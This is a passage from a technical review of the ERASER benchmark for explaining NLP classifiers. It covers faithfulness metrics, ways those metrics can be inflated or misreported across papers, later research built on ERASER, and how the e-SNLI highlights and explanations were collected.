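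Training on erased texts wouldn't reliably prevent the trick either, because a detector could still recognise a text with gaps even if the model had become familiar with them. Hsia and colleagues doubt that fixing the distribution solves the underlying problem, and say that researchers still lack a positive argument for the repaired tests.

They also got good scores on EVAL-X, which uses a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts, with highlights that contained no information about how the classifier had reached its answer. For each film review, they took the classifier's answer and highlighted the words that occurred most disproportionately with that answer in the training data. With ten words highlighted per review, the evaluator recovered the correct label 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's own 92.5% to pass the test. Training the evaluator on masked texts makes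 the test of whether words support a label fairer, but it isn't enough to show that a particular model used those words.

### Searching for the best score

A simpler way to raise the scores is to leave the model unchanged and search for the rationale that scores best. Hase and colleagues do this with Parallel Local Search, which runs ten searches in parallel and returns the best result. Each search starts from a random rationale of the permitted size, tries a similar one, and keeps the change if the score improves.

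Each method was allowed about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. On BoolQ with ordinary models, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.73, compared with 0.52 for LIME and 0.56 for a random baseline that took the best of many random rationales. Only the search consistently beat the random baseline. LIME did worse than the baseline on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone should use LIME instead of searching directly for the highest score, if a high score means a good explanation. They searched with beam search, which Normalized AOPC also uses to find its limits on longer texts. On film-review sentences, beam search's rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, and it ran slightly faster.

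They tested the Goodhart worry in several ways. They scored the rankings on related measures that the search hadn't optimised. On average, deleting 25.2% of the words in the search's order was enough to change the model's answer, against 28.1% for LIME. They also shuffled the rankings slightly, in case the search had found words that mattered only in one odd combination. The search's scores fell a little faster than those of other methods but remained better.

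The related measures add little evidence, because most of them also delete words and observe how the model responds. A test by Zhou and Shah is more informative because they knew what the model had to use. They gave the reviews random labels and then inserted clues, such as "terrible" for one label and "excellent" for the other. A model could succeed only by using the clues, so a faithful explanation should highlight them.

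When the clues were single words, both the search and LIME found all of them. When only one class received an inserted sentence, the search found 92% of the inserted words and LIME found 84%. When both classes received one, the search found 67% and LIME 72%. Zhou and Shah explain that deleting "A total waste of time" doesn't turn a text into an example of the other class, because that would require replacing it with a positive sentence. Deletion scores are poorly suited to such evidence, so optimising them doesn't help.

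A researcher can legitimately search for the words whose removal lowers a model's confidence most, if that is all they claim to have found. An engineer looking for a spurious clue like "village" might want exactly those words. But the high score isn't evidence that the explanation is good in any wider sense, because the search chose the explanation for its score. Independent evidence has to come from something like the inserted clues, or from showing that the explanations help people do a real task, which Zhou and Shah recommend.

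The search also makes the out-of-distribution problem more serious, since it covers hundreds of erased texts and keeps those with the most extreme results. Zhou and Shah deleted words from the input to an ordinary model and set this problem aside. Hase and colleagues recommend searching only on models trained with erased texts, which seems safer.

### Do the scores prefer real explanations to random ones?

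Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) found in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* that the scores work reasonably well on an easy test despite these problems. They paired a real explanation of a prediction with random importance scores for the same text, and measured how often each metric rated the real explanation as better. They call this percentage diagnosticity.

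The comparison covered six metrics on three datasets, with 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model. The two models were BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). The last column shows the average number of model runs each metric needs per text.

| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
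| Monotonicity: does confidence rise as more important words are added? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between each word's importance and the effect of removing it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Does deleting the top word change the answer? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric did so badly because deleting one word rarely changes the model's answer. The real and random explanations then tie, and a tie counts as a failure. ERASER's two scores came first and second on average, but monotonicity was almost as good. The clearer advantage of ERASER's scores is that they need far fewer model runs.

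About 75% is well above chance, but the scores still got roughly one pair in four wrong. Some of these errors may come from the test's assumption that a real explanation is more faithful than a random one. An explanation method can fail on a particular text, so even a perfect metric might fall short of 100%.

However, two of the methods that supplied the real explanations, LIME and leaving out one word at a time, work by removing words and observing the model. A metric that also removes words is likely to favour them, even if unfamiliar inputs mislead the metric and the methods in the same way. Random scores are also a weak baseline. Researchers usually want to compare two serious methods, and different metrics can rank those very differently. Chan and colleagues give the example of a snippet praising "a cop story". Sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation last of four, while a metric based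 on the share of words to delete ranked it first.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests metrics for written explanations by pairing each explanation with one that should be wrong for a known reason, rather than with a random one. It edits models to provide better evidence of which explanation in each pair is faithful. A similar test for highlights would be more demanding than a comparison with random scores.

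### Erasing words by degrees

To compute its scores, ERASER either deletes a word completely or leaves it alone. If two methods select the same two words, they get the same score, even if one gives the words equal weight and the other gives nearly all the weight to one of them. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras propose soft erasure, which accounts for the size of each importance score.

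Soft erasure randomly sets some of the numbers that represent each token to zero. Suppose "miserable" has an importance of 0.8 and "the" has 0.1. For soft comprehensiveness, about 80% of the numbers for "miserable" and 10% of those for "the" become zero. For soft sufficiency, the method keeps those shares instead. Researchers no longer have to choose a rationale length, and important words don't have to disappear entirely.

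Zhao and Aletras repeated the test against random explanations on four datasets, using scores normalised for the model's confidence on a blank input. Soft comprehensiveness gave the real explanation a better score 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% and 34.9%. Soft erasure was consistently better, but its results were still weak. Ordinary comprehensiveness did much worse than the roughly 75% Chan and colleagues reported.

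The two studies share two datasets, so the gap is surprising. One possible reason is that the normalised scores count every rise in confidence as 0, which creates ties, and ties count as failures. Another is that none of Zhao and Aletras's five explanation methods works by removing words, so none had a built-in advantage on the metrics. Neither reason seems enough to explain the whole difference. Until someone explains the rest, I would be cautious about citing Chan and colleagues' percentages as a general property of ERASER's scores.

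Soft erasure doesn't clearly solve the out-of-distribution problem either. A word embedding with 80% of its values set to zero doesn't match any word in the training data. Soft erasure also creates a new problem, because methods differ in the size of the scores they give. If one method's scores average 0.5 and another's average 0.01, the soft comprehensiveness test erases about half of the information for the first and almost none for the second. The first will probably score higher even if both rank the words identically.

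*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that soft scores may penalise methods unfairly for this reason, and adjusts them for the amount of information each method is expected to erase. Results based on the unadjusted scores should be interpreted with some care, including those in *Noiser* (2025), which uses the sum of the two soft scores as its final measure of faithfulness for explanations of large language models.

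### Models with nothing to find

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) examined models that had learned nothing useful. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. The models had no pattern to learn and performed at about chance level, so an unbiased explanation method should spread its top choices evenly over the 20 positions.

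The methods didn't do this. Plain gradients, for example, strongly favoured the beginning of the text in some of the tests. But on the sequences where the researchers calculated faithfulness, every method scored between 0.00 and 0.01 on comprehensiveness and between −0.07 and 0.00 on sufficiency. These scores didn't show that plain gradients were more biased than the other methods. The paper's prose swaps the definitions of the two scores, although its formulas follow ERASER's. The swap makes little difference here because both scores were close to 0.

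Kamp, Bakker and Blok conclude that the scores can't detect this kind of bias in models that have failed to learn their task. I think the scores were correct here, because deleting one comma from a meaningless sequence shouldn't affect such a model, and it didn't. Sufficiency can mislead when read alone, because a score of 0 normally means that a rationale is excellent. When comprehensiveness is also 0, the model probably isn't using the text, as seemed to be the case with ERASER's first classifier for Evidence Inference. Kamp, Bakker and Blok suggest using the scores this way to check a model before anyone tries to explain it.

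## How researchers have used ERASER since 2020

Researchers can use ERASER to rank systems, or they can use only its annotated texts or its scoring formulas. Since 2020, they have mostly used the texts or the formulas and set up their own comparisons.

### The results board and the public test sets

DeYoung and colleagues promised a leaderboard but preferred to call it a "results board", because the quality of a rationale depends on what people will use it for. Someone reviewing a clinical trial may want every sentence that reports the outcome, but one sentence is enough for someone checking a claim about the Eiffel Tower. A single ranking would suit one of these readers better than the other.

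DeYoung and colleagues planned to collect more annotations on unreleased parts of some datasets, so that researchers could test their systems on hidden data. It is unclear whether these hidden tests ever appeared. In the Salesforce announcement, they list the tasks, code and documentation but don't mention a leaderboard or hidden tests. Hugging Face hosts the film reviews under an account called "eraser-benchmark", but at the end of 2024 that page held only data files and listed the licence as "unknown". Researchers who compare new systems with ERASER's first models copy the numbers from the ERASER paper or rerun the models.

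Anyone can try several versions of a system on a public test set and report the best result, so this kind of tuning is hard to rule out. The risk is greatest for the film reviews, because their test set has only 200 reviews. If a system's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about two points. The best of ten equally good versions would score about 93% on average if their errors were independent. Real versions share many errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but many published improvements are no larger than this.

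ERASER's test questions for BoolQ and MultiRC come from those datasets' original validation sets. Anyone who had developed a model for SuperGLUE in the usual way would already have used those questions to choose between versions. A later project that started from such a model would not be testing it on new questions, even if nobody had trained on them.

### Choosing one sentence at a time

Some of the best results on ERASER's metrics came within months of the final ERASER paper. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) built a model that needs no human rationales in training. It splits a document into sentences and tries to answer the question from each sentence separately, as well as from the question alone. Each attempt produces a prediction and a confidence score, and the model keeps the most confident prediction, with the sentence it came from as the rationale.

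During training, the model minimises a weighted sum of the errors from all these attempts:

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

Here lᵢ is the error when the model reads only sentence i, cᵢ is its confidence, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the most confident predictions. The weights add up to 1, so the model can't lower its loss by giving every sentence low confidence. The loss is lowest when the sentence with high confidence leads to the right answer.

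On FEVER, which involves fact-checking against a single article, this model had an IOU F1 of 0.756 without human rationales and 0.873 with them, compared with 0.835 for ERASER's BERT-to-BERT pipeline. Its task F1 without human rationales was 0.901, compared with 0.902 for an ordinary BERT classifier that read the full text, so showing the evidence barely reduced performance.

On the film reviews, the model's IOU F1 was 0.032 without human rationales and 0.070 with them. These scores are low partly because annotators marked phrases, while the model returns sentences. When Glockner and colleagues converted the marks to sentences and compared each selection with the closest human rationale, the scores rose to 0.404 and 0.726.

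The version without human rationales also failed at the task itself, with an F1 of 0.533. It recognised 93% of the negative validation reviews but only 32% of the positive ones. Film reviews contain both praise and criticism, so a sentence praising the actors may come from a negative review. Training on isolated sentences teaches the model to label clear praise as negative, or to give it less weight. FEVER articles, by contrast, rarely contain evidence on both sides of a claim.

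Glockner and colleagues also used the rationales to examine the datasets. Every MultiRC question is supposed to require at least two sentences to answer, but their three single-sentence models all answered the same 2,314 of the 4,848 test instances correctly. An ordinary BERT model that read the whole paragraph had an F1 of 0.933 on those instances and 0.118 on the 641 that none of the three solved. A high score on MultiRC is therefore weak evidence that a model combines sentences.

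On MultiRC, training the model on human rationales hardly improved its overall performance, but when it correctly rejected an answer, the share of its chosen sentences that people had marked rose from 36% to 80%. Without this training, the model seems to have been able to reject an answer just because it found no support for it. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the supervised model may select some sentences because of the training penalty rather than because it needs them. If so, the training made its rationales more plausible but somewhat less faithful.

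### Controlling how much a model selects

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, worked on the length of rationales. Earlier hard-selection models paid a price for every word they selected, and it was difficult to set that price so that the rationales came out at a useful length. Paranjape and colleagues instead specify the share of sentences that the model should select, π, and penalise departures from it. If the model selects sentence j with probability pⱼ, the training loss is

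prediction error + β Σⱼ [pⱼ log(pⱼ/π) + (1 − pⱼ) log((1 − pⱼ)/(1 − π))]

The term in brackets is zero when pⱼ equals π and grows as the difference between them increases, and β sets the term's weight. A sentence can still have a high probability of selection if selecting it reduces the prediction error enough. At test time, the model selects the top fraction π of the sentences in each text.

This model outperformed versions with the older penalty on all five ERASER datasets tested, in both task performance and agreement with human annotators. The paper doesn't compare it with a random selection of the same size, so the table adds a rough estimate of that baseline, calculated from the token F1 for selecting the whole text.

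| Dataset | Share of sentences selected | Token F1, whole text | Token F1, random selection (estimate) | Token F1, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 0.337 | 0.20 | 0.427 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 0.291 | 0.20 | 0.249 |
| Movie Reviews | 40% | 0.351 | 0.28 | 0.275 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 0.118 | 0.10 | 0.128 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 0.064 | 0.06 | 0.069 |

The model clearly found the evidence in FEVER. On the film reviews, its selections matched the human annotations no better than random ones would, but its task F1 was still 0.840. Any two fifths of a review's sentences are usually enough to tell whether the critic liked the film.

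BERT can't process a document as long as a clinical trial article, so Paranjape and colleagues first used word overlap with the question to choose one stretch of text. Only 51.8% of the stretches chosen for Evidence Inference contained any human-marked evidence, so the model that selected rationales often had no marked evidence to select.

They also trained a version with human rationales for a quarter of the training examples. On MultiRC, this raised token F1 from 0.249 to 0.540 and brought the task score to 0.664, close to the 0.668 of a model given the full input. The version they call unsupervised also made some use of human rationales, because they chose its settings by IOU F1 on the validation set, a score that requires annotated rationales.

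### Training a model to score well

Other researchers made ERASER's scores part of the training itself. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, trained a classifier together with a second network, the extractor, which gives every token an importance score. The training loss has four parts:

loss = task error + α_c × comprehensiveness loss + α_s × sufficiency loss + α_p × disagreement with human rationales

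The α's are weights. Selecting the top tokens is all-or-nothing, as in ERASER's joint model, so by default the faithfulness losses adjust only the classifier. The extractor learns to imitate human highlights, and the classifier learns to depend on whatever the extractor highlights. This is a reasonable way to build a model that people can follow, but it doesn't help explain an existing model.

It also means the scores can rise without the explanations improving. In one test on SST, a dataset of short film-review snippets, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues trained the classifier with random importance scores as its highlights. Comprehensiveness was 0.171, higher than the 0.119 for integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier, though sufficiency was worse. Hsia and colleagues showed with their detector trick that someone could inflate comprehensiveness on purpose, but in this test ordinary training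 raised it for meaningless highlights.

The baseline score of 0.119 is low because the main comparison, to save time, calculated integrated gradients in only three steps between the blank input and the real one. With 50 steps, comprehensiveness was 0.265. The best *UNIREX* version scored 0.319, with a standard deviation of 0.090, so its lead over the 50-step baseline is uncertain. It had a clearer advantage in AUPRC, at 0.858 compared with 0.577 for 50-step integrated gradients, and in speed, producing a rationale in less than a hundredth of the time.

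To summarise results, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues restored the overall ranking that ERASER had avoided. For each measure, they give the worst method in the comparison 0 and the best 1, and place the others in between:

normalised gain = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

UNIREX calculates a single score by averaging the gains in faithfulness, plausibility and task performance with equal weight, after reversing the direction of measures such as sufficiency, where lower is better. On this score, its best version beat the strongest baselines by an average of 32.9% across five datasets.

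This number is hard to interpret because the scale depends on which methods are in the comparison. If three methods have accuracies of 93.0%, 93.5% and 94.0%, their gains are 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a fourth method with an accuracy of 74% changes the first three gains to 0.95, 0.975 and 1. A method can therefore move up the composite ranking just because a method that performs badly was added.

Their user study is more informative than the composite. Five people looked at highlighted snippets and guessed which answer each model had given. For one competing method, trained on human rationales, they guessed correctly only 41.2% of the time, although its highlights agreed well with human ones. The method often predicted the wrong label while highlighting good evidence for the correct one. Overlap scores can't reveal this because they are calculated without the model's prediction.

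### Human rationales as lessons

Researchers can also use human highlights to train better classifiers, which was their original purpose in 2007. In *ER-TEST* (2022), Joshi, Chan and colleagues studied explanation regularisation, which penalises a classifier when the words that influence it differ from the words people marked. Earlier studies of whether this improves accuracy had mixed results. Joshi and colleagues suspected that researchers had tested on the wrong data, since texts from the same source as the training set may contain the same misleading shortcuts.

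They trained sentiment classifiers on SST and tested them on other kinds of reviews, including ERASER's full-length film reviews. They also trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs from more varied sources. The table shows two measures of the difference between the model's importance scores and the human marks. Absolute error is the average gap between them, while the order penalty only requires marked words to rank above unmarked ones.

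| Test data | Ordinary training | Absolute error | Order penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (familiar), accuracy | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| ERASER film reviews (new), accuracy | 89.8% | 95.5% | 84.5% |
| e-SNLI (familiar), F1 | 76.2 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| MNLI (new), F1 | 46.2 | 52.4 | 55.3 |

The differences are much larger on unfamiliar data, as Joshi and colleagues expected, but they are less reliable than they look. With ordinary training, accuracy on the film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three runs, more than the 5.7-point gain, and the order penalty made results on those reviews worse. The e-SNLI classifier started from an F1 of 76.2, while ERASER's own classifier reached 96.0 on the same dataset. A stronger classifier might have less to learn from the highlights.

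Sentiment classification may not require highlights of individual texts. Joshi and colleagues replaced them with a general list of positive and negative words and got 95.8% accuracy on the film reviews, slightly above the 94.8% with human highlights. The word list did worse on tests with small edits that reverse a sentence's meaning, where noticing the emotional words is not enough.

They also timed 178 crowd workers. On average, labeling a snippet took 141 seconds, highlighting one that already had a label took 110, and doing both took 263, close to the doubling that Zaidan and colleagues had observed. Half an hour of highlighting existing examples improved results on unfamiliar reviews about as much as 24 hours of labeling new ones, although the benefit of highlighting soon levelled off. For someone with a small labeled dataset and a few hours, adding highlights looks like the better choice.

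### Which datasets researchers choose

Few papers use all seven datasets. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses ERASER's film reviews and e-SNLI to study large language models. The table compares its choice of datasets with those of the four papers above.

| Paper | ERASER datasets | Stated reason for leaving others out |
|---|---|---|
| Glockner and colleagues | FEVER, MultiRC, Movie Reviews | texts of only a sentence or two, or too long for the computer's memory |
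| Paranjape and colleagues | FEVER, MultiRC, Movie Reviews, BoolQ, Evidence Inference | CoS-E and e-SNLI have very short inputs and word-level marks, and often need outside knowledge |
| Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues | Movie Reviews, MultiRC, CoS-E, e-SNLI | none |
| Joshi and colleagues | e-SNLI, and Movie Reviews as a test set only | none |
| *Counterfactual Self-Explanations* | Movie Reviews, e-SNLI | none |

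These choices are mostly sensible. Selecting sentences is of little use when the input has only two, and BERT can't process a 5,000-token article at once. But the choices make it harder to compare results across papers, which was ERASER's original aim. Only the film reviews appear in all five papers, and they have by far the smallest test set, so the most widely shared results are also the noisiest. Evidence Inference and BoolQ, which have the longest documents and are closest to the work of a medical reviewer or researcher, appear only once.

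Memory limits are a weaker reason to avoid long texts now than they were in 2020. The network that Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues used could already process 4,096 tokens at once, enough for many BoolQ articles, and current language models can process much longer texts.

### Large language models

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tests ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with one billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A counterfactual self-explanation is a model's own edit of a text, meant to change the model's answer. For the fishing village review, the model might replace "miserable" with "brisk". The study uses ERASER's human rationales to check whether such edits fall on the parts of the text that people consider relevant.

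This use avoids a weakness of deletion, because an edited review can still be grammatical. The human marks are less suitable for neutral pairs in e-SNLI, because annotators could highlight only the second sentence, and changing the first is often the easiest way to change the answer. For example, "A man is holding a guitar" and "The man is a musician" are a neutral pair. Changing the first sentence to "A professional guitarist is holding a guitar" turns the pair into an entailment, but annotators were not allowed to mark any words in that sentence. Low agreement between the edits and the human marks on neutral pairs would therefore be weak evidence about the model.

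Public test data is a bigger concern for large language models than it was for BERT, because developers train them on huge collections of web text and ERASER's film reviews have been online for about two decades. A model may have seen a review, and possibly its label, during training.

ERASER's faithfulness scores are hard to apply to models that explain their predictions in sentences. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still presents comprehensiveness and sufficiency as ways to test rationales, but notes that such measures don't suit natural-language explanations. If a model writes "the critic found the film slow", the review may contain no matching words to delete. The scores remain usable when a language model chooses from a fixed list of labels and researchers can read the probability of each one. ERASER's original classifiers met both conditions, but some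 commercial services return only text.

### The same names for different calculations

Researchers have used ERASER's scores more widely than its datasets. Kamp and colleagues measured sufficiency on HateXplain, which isn't part of ERASER, and Muscato and colleagues used the overlap scores on the same dataset. The toolkits ferret and EvalxNLP include code for versions of the scores, so researchers can apply them to new texts without using ERASER's datasets. Many people now encounter the formulas outside the paper that defined them, and the definitions have gradually changed.

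Some sources also describe ERASER's scores imprecisely. Salesforce's announcement of the benchmark called sufficiency the extent to which the model actually used the rationale, but a rationale can be sufficient even if the model relied on other words, as in the review with both "dull" and "dreary". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes the ideal as a large change in comprehensiveness without a loss of accuracy on the rationale alone. But ERASER scores rationales against the model's original answer, even when that answer is wrong, so a rationale can have perfect sufficiency and zero accuracy. Another survey, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), introduces ERASER as a method for measuring plausibility, although the benchmark also measures faithfulness.

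Changes to how a metric is calculated are more harmful because they affect the scores. Paranjape and colleagues lowered the threshold for a matching passage from 0.5 to 0.1 but kept the name IOU F1. At the lower threshold, a single sentence of average length from the right BoolQ passage counts as a match, with an overlap of about 0.18. When they reran the BERT-to-BERT pipeline on BoolQ, its IOU F1 was 0.315, six times the 0.052 in the ERASER paper, while token F1 rose only from 0.134 to 0.184. They report that they couldn't reproduce the original results, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

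The next table shows how misleading a simple list of published scores would be.

| System | Human rationales in training | Threshold | FEVER, IOU F1 | Movie Reviews, IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-to-BERT, original | yes | 0.5 | 0.835 | 0.075 |
| BERT-to-BERT, run again by Paranjape and colleagues | yes | 0.1 | 0.817 | 0.157 |
| Glockner and colleagues | yes | 0.5 | 0.873 | 0.070 |
| Glockner and colleagues | no | 0.5 | 0.756 | 0.032 |
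| Paranjape and colleagues | for a quarter of examples | 0.1 | 0.666 | 0.434 |
| Paranjape and colleagues | no | 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.396 |

On the film reviews, the model of Paranjape and colleagues appears to be twelve times as good as that of Glockner and colleagues when neither uses human rationales, but much of this gap could come from Paranjape and colleagues' lower threshold for counting a match. On FEVER, Glockner and colleagues scored higher even with their stricter threshold. Lowering it could only have added matches, so their model agreed better with people there. Choosing a single sentence probably helped, since most FEVER claims have one marked sentence and the other model always selects a fifth of the article.

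The way researchers calculate the faithfulness scores varies too. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues average over the five rationale lengths and leave out the empty rationale that ERASER's formula includes, so a comprehensiveness of 0.30 in their paper would be 0.25 under ERASER's.

Papers even compute the task score differently. ERASER gives every label equal weight when it averages F1, while Paranjape and colleagues weight labels by how often they occur. On a dataset with many more "yes" than "no" answers, a model that rarely predicts "no" scores higher with their weighting.

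These differences usually don't affect comparisons within one paper, because one program scores every system. To compare systems from different papers, researchers need each system's rationales so they can score them all with the same code. If researchers published each system's selected tokens and its probabilities on the altered texts, others could do this without retraining the systems.

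## The e-SNLI corpus of highlights and written explanations

Most of ERASER's instances come from e-SNLI. The e-SNLI annotators highlighted words and wrote a free-text explanation for each label, but ERASER uses only the highlights. Camburu and colleagues built the corpus in 2018 mainly for the explanations, and collected the highlights as a step towards them.

### Natural language inference

The task behind e-SNLI is natural language inference, in which each example is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise shows that the hypothesis is true, contradiction if it shows that the hypothesis is false, and neutral if it shows neither.

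The sentence pairs in e-SNLI come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), whose premises are captions of photographs. Crowd workers who hadn't seen the photographs wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption.

The table shows one sentence pair per label, each with an annotator's explanation. The entailment and contradiction pairs come from the 2018 paper, and the neutral pair comes from a follow-up, *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019).

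| Label | Premise | Hypothesis | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck. | A man is touching a truck. | Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it. |
| Contradiction | An adult dressed in black holds a stick. | An adult is walking away, empty-handed. | Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed. |
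| Neutral | Two doctors perform surgery on patient. | Two doctors are performing surgery on a man. | Not every patient is a man. |

### Highlight first, then write

It is hard to control the quality of sentences that crowd workers write freely, so Camburu and colleagues divided the job into two steps. The worker saw both sentences and the correct label, and first highlighted the words that seemed essential to the label. The rules depended on the label:

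- For entailment, the worker had to highlight at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, the worker had to highlight at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, the worker could highlight only the hypothesis, a rule meant to stop workers from confusing the two sentences.

The worker then wrote an explanation that had to use at least half of the highlighted words, spelled the same way. Requiring all of them might have forced workers to write ungrammatical sentences. The explanation was also supposed to make sense without the sentence pair, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women."

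A program in the worker's browser rejected explanations of fewer than three tokens and copies of either sentence. Camburu and colleagues also checked that each explanation contained some words the worker hadn't highlighted, because a good explanation has to connect the highlighted words.

e-SNLI has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair, roughly 608,000 in total. The paper reports 6,325 workers with an average of 860 explanations each, but that would make 5.4 million explanations, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite the average of 860 when they warn that models can learn the habits of a small group of annotators. If the number of workers is right, the average is closer to 100 and the risk is smaller.

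### Filtering and error rates

Some workers passed the checks with a formula such as "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]", which repeats both sentences and gives no reason. Camburu and colleagues listed these templates (56, by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count). They filled in each template with a pair's premise and hypothesis, then flagged the pair's explanation if it was fewer than ten single-character edits from the result. They flagged 11% of the explanations this way, and workers wrote new ones.

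The filter was narrow. It missed the explanation about the pickup truck, which follows "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" quite closely, because that explanation leaves out the orange vest and a few other words.

To measure quality, Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations and gave partial credit to those that covered only some of the required points. The error rate was 9.62% overall, 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailments. SNLI has about the same number of pairs for each label, but the overall rate is lower than the average of the three rates, 12.06%, perhaps because the sample contained few entailment pairs.

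Entailment was the hardest label to explain, partly because many workers saved time by giving only one of the required points. Also, many entailed hypotheses are little more than shortened premises, so workers could only repeat them.

The explanations do worse when judged as logical arguments. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, translated samples from e-SNLI and two sets of science questions into formal logic. For e-SNLI, they used only entailment pairs and checked whether the premise and explanation together prove the hypothesis. Most explanations across the three datasets failed. For example, if the premise is "A woman is in a park" and the hypothesis is "A person is outdoors", the explanation "A woman is a person" omits that parks are outdoors.

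Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) automated this check in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*. A language model translates the sentences into logic, and a theorem prover searches for a proof. If it finds none, the language model revises the explanation at the step that failed. On 100 e-SNLI pairs, the prover initially accepted 32% to 41% of the explanations, depending on the language model. After up to ten rounds of revision, the best system reached 95%.

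An earlier version of the system accepted only 13% to 31%, so some of the failures come from poor translation into logic and not from the explanations. Most readers also know that parks are outdoors, so leaving out a step like this matters much less when a person reads the explanation than when a program uses it as a proof.

### Why highlights fail for neutral pairs

In the surgery example, a worker could highlight "man" in the hypothesis but not "patient" in the premise, even though the label depends on how the two words are related. If the premise had mentioned "a bearded man" instead of a patient, the label would be entailment, and if it had mentioned "a pregnant woman", the label would be contradiction. The highlighted "man" in the hypothesis would be the same in all three cases. The written explanation, "Not every patient is a man", includes both words and the relationship between them.

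Letting workers highlight the premise would have helped here, but not in pairs where the premise contains nothing relevant to highlight. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of the premise "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" paired with a hypothesis in which he is running on the sidewalk. They conclude that only the written explanation really justifies a neutral label, and they advise against using such highlights to evaluate models.

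About a third of e-SNLI's pairs are neutral, so this affects a large part of the human highlights that ERASER uses to measure plausibility. A model can overlap more with those highlights on neutral pairs by learning never to select words from the premise, but that rule comes from the annotation form and has nothing to do with why the label is right.

Highlights also leave out information for the other two labels. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that highlights "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". A reader can't tell whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or even whether it has paired the right words. In *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze (2023) makes the same objection and calls the highlights a by-product that shouldn't count as explanations.

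Annotators who highlight the same words can also give different reasons. In an example from *LiTEx*, two annotators each highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. *LiTEx* sorts such reasons into eight types, including word meaning, logical conflict and factual knowledge. In 61.2% of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, the explanations for a single label included more than one type.

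In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained a model to highlight words in e-SNLI sentence pairs as people do. Its highlights had a token F1 of 0.80 with the human ones when it predicted the right label, and 0.70 when it predicted the wrong one. A model can therefore highlight most of the relevant words and still predict the wrong label.

### The first experiments

Earlier research had shown that a network could predict 67% of SNLI's labels from the hypothesis alone, because the workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words with certain labels. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "outdoors" mostly in entailments. Camburu and colleagues tested whether explanations were as easy to guess. Given only the hypothesis, a network got 66 of 100 labels right, but only about 7 of 100 explanations. They took this to mean that explanations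 are about ten times as hard to produce from such clues.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because writing a correct explanation is harder than picking one of three labels, even when the model sees the premise. Their first full model got 80 of the same 100 labels right and wrote about 28 correct explanations. Removing the premise reduced the number of correct labels by about a sixth and the number of correct explanations by about three quarters. This still supports their conclusion, but less strongly.

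That model first predicts a label and then writes an explanation for it, one word at a time, starting from the label. Training minimises

α × label error + (1 − α) × explanation error

where α balances the two tasks. Camburu and colleagues chose α = 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy on the validation set.

They also tried the reverse order, in which one network writes an explanation from the two sentences and a second predicts the label from that explanation alone. The table compares the designs. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, and the percentages cover only the pairs with correctly predicted labels.

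| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% | 22.40 |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.80% | 24.14 |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 27.58 |

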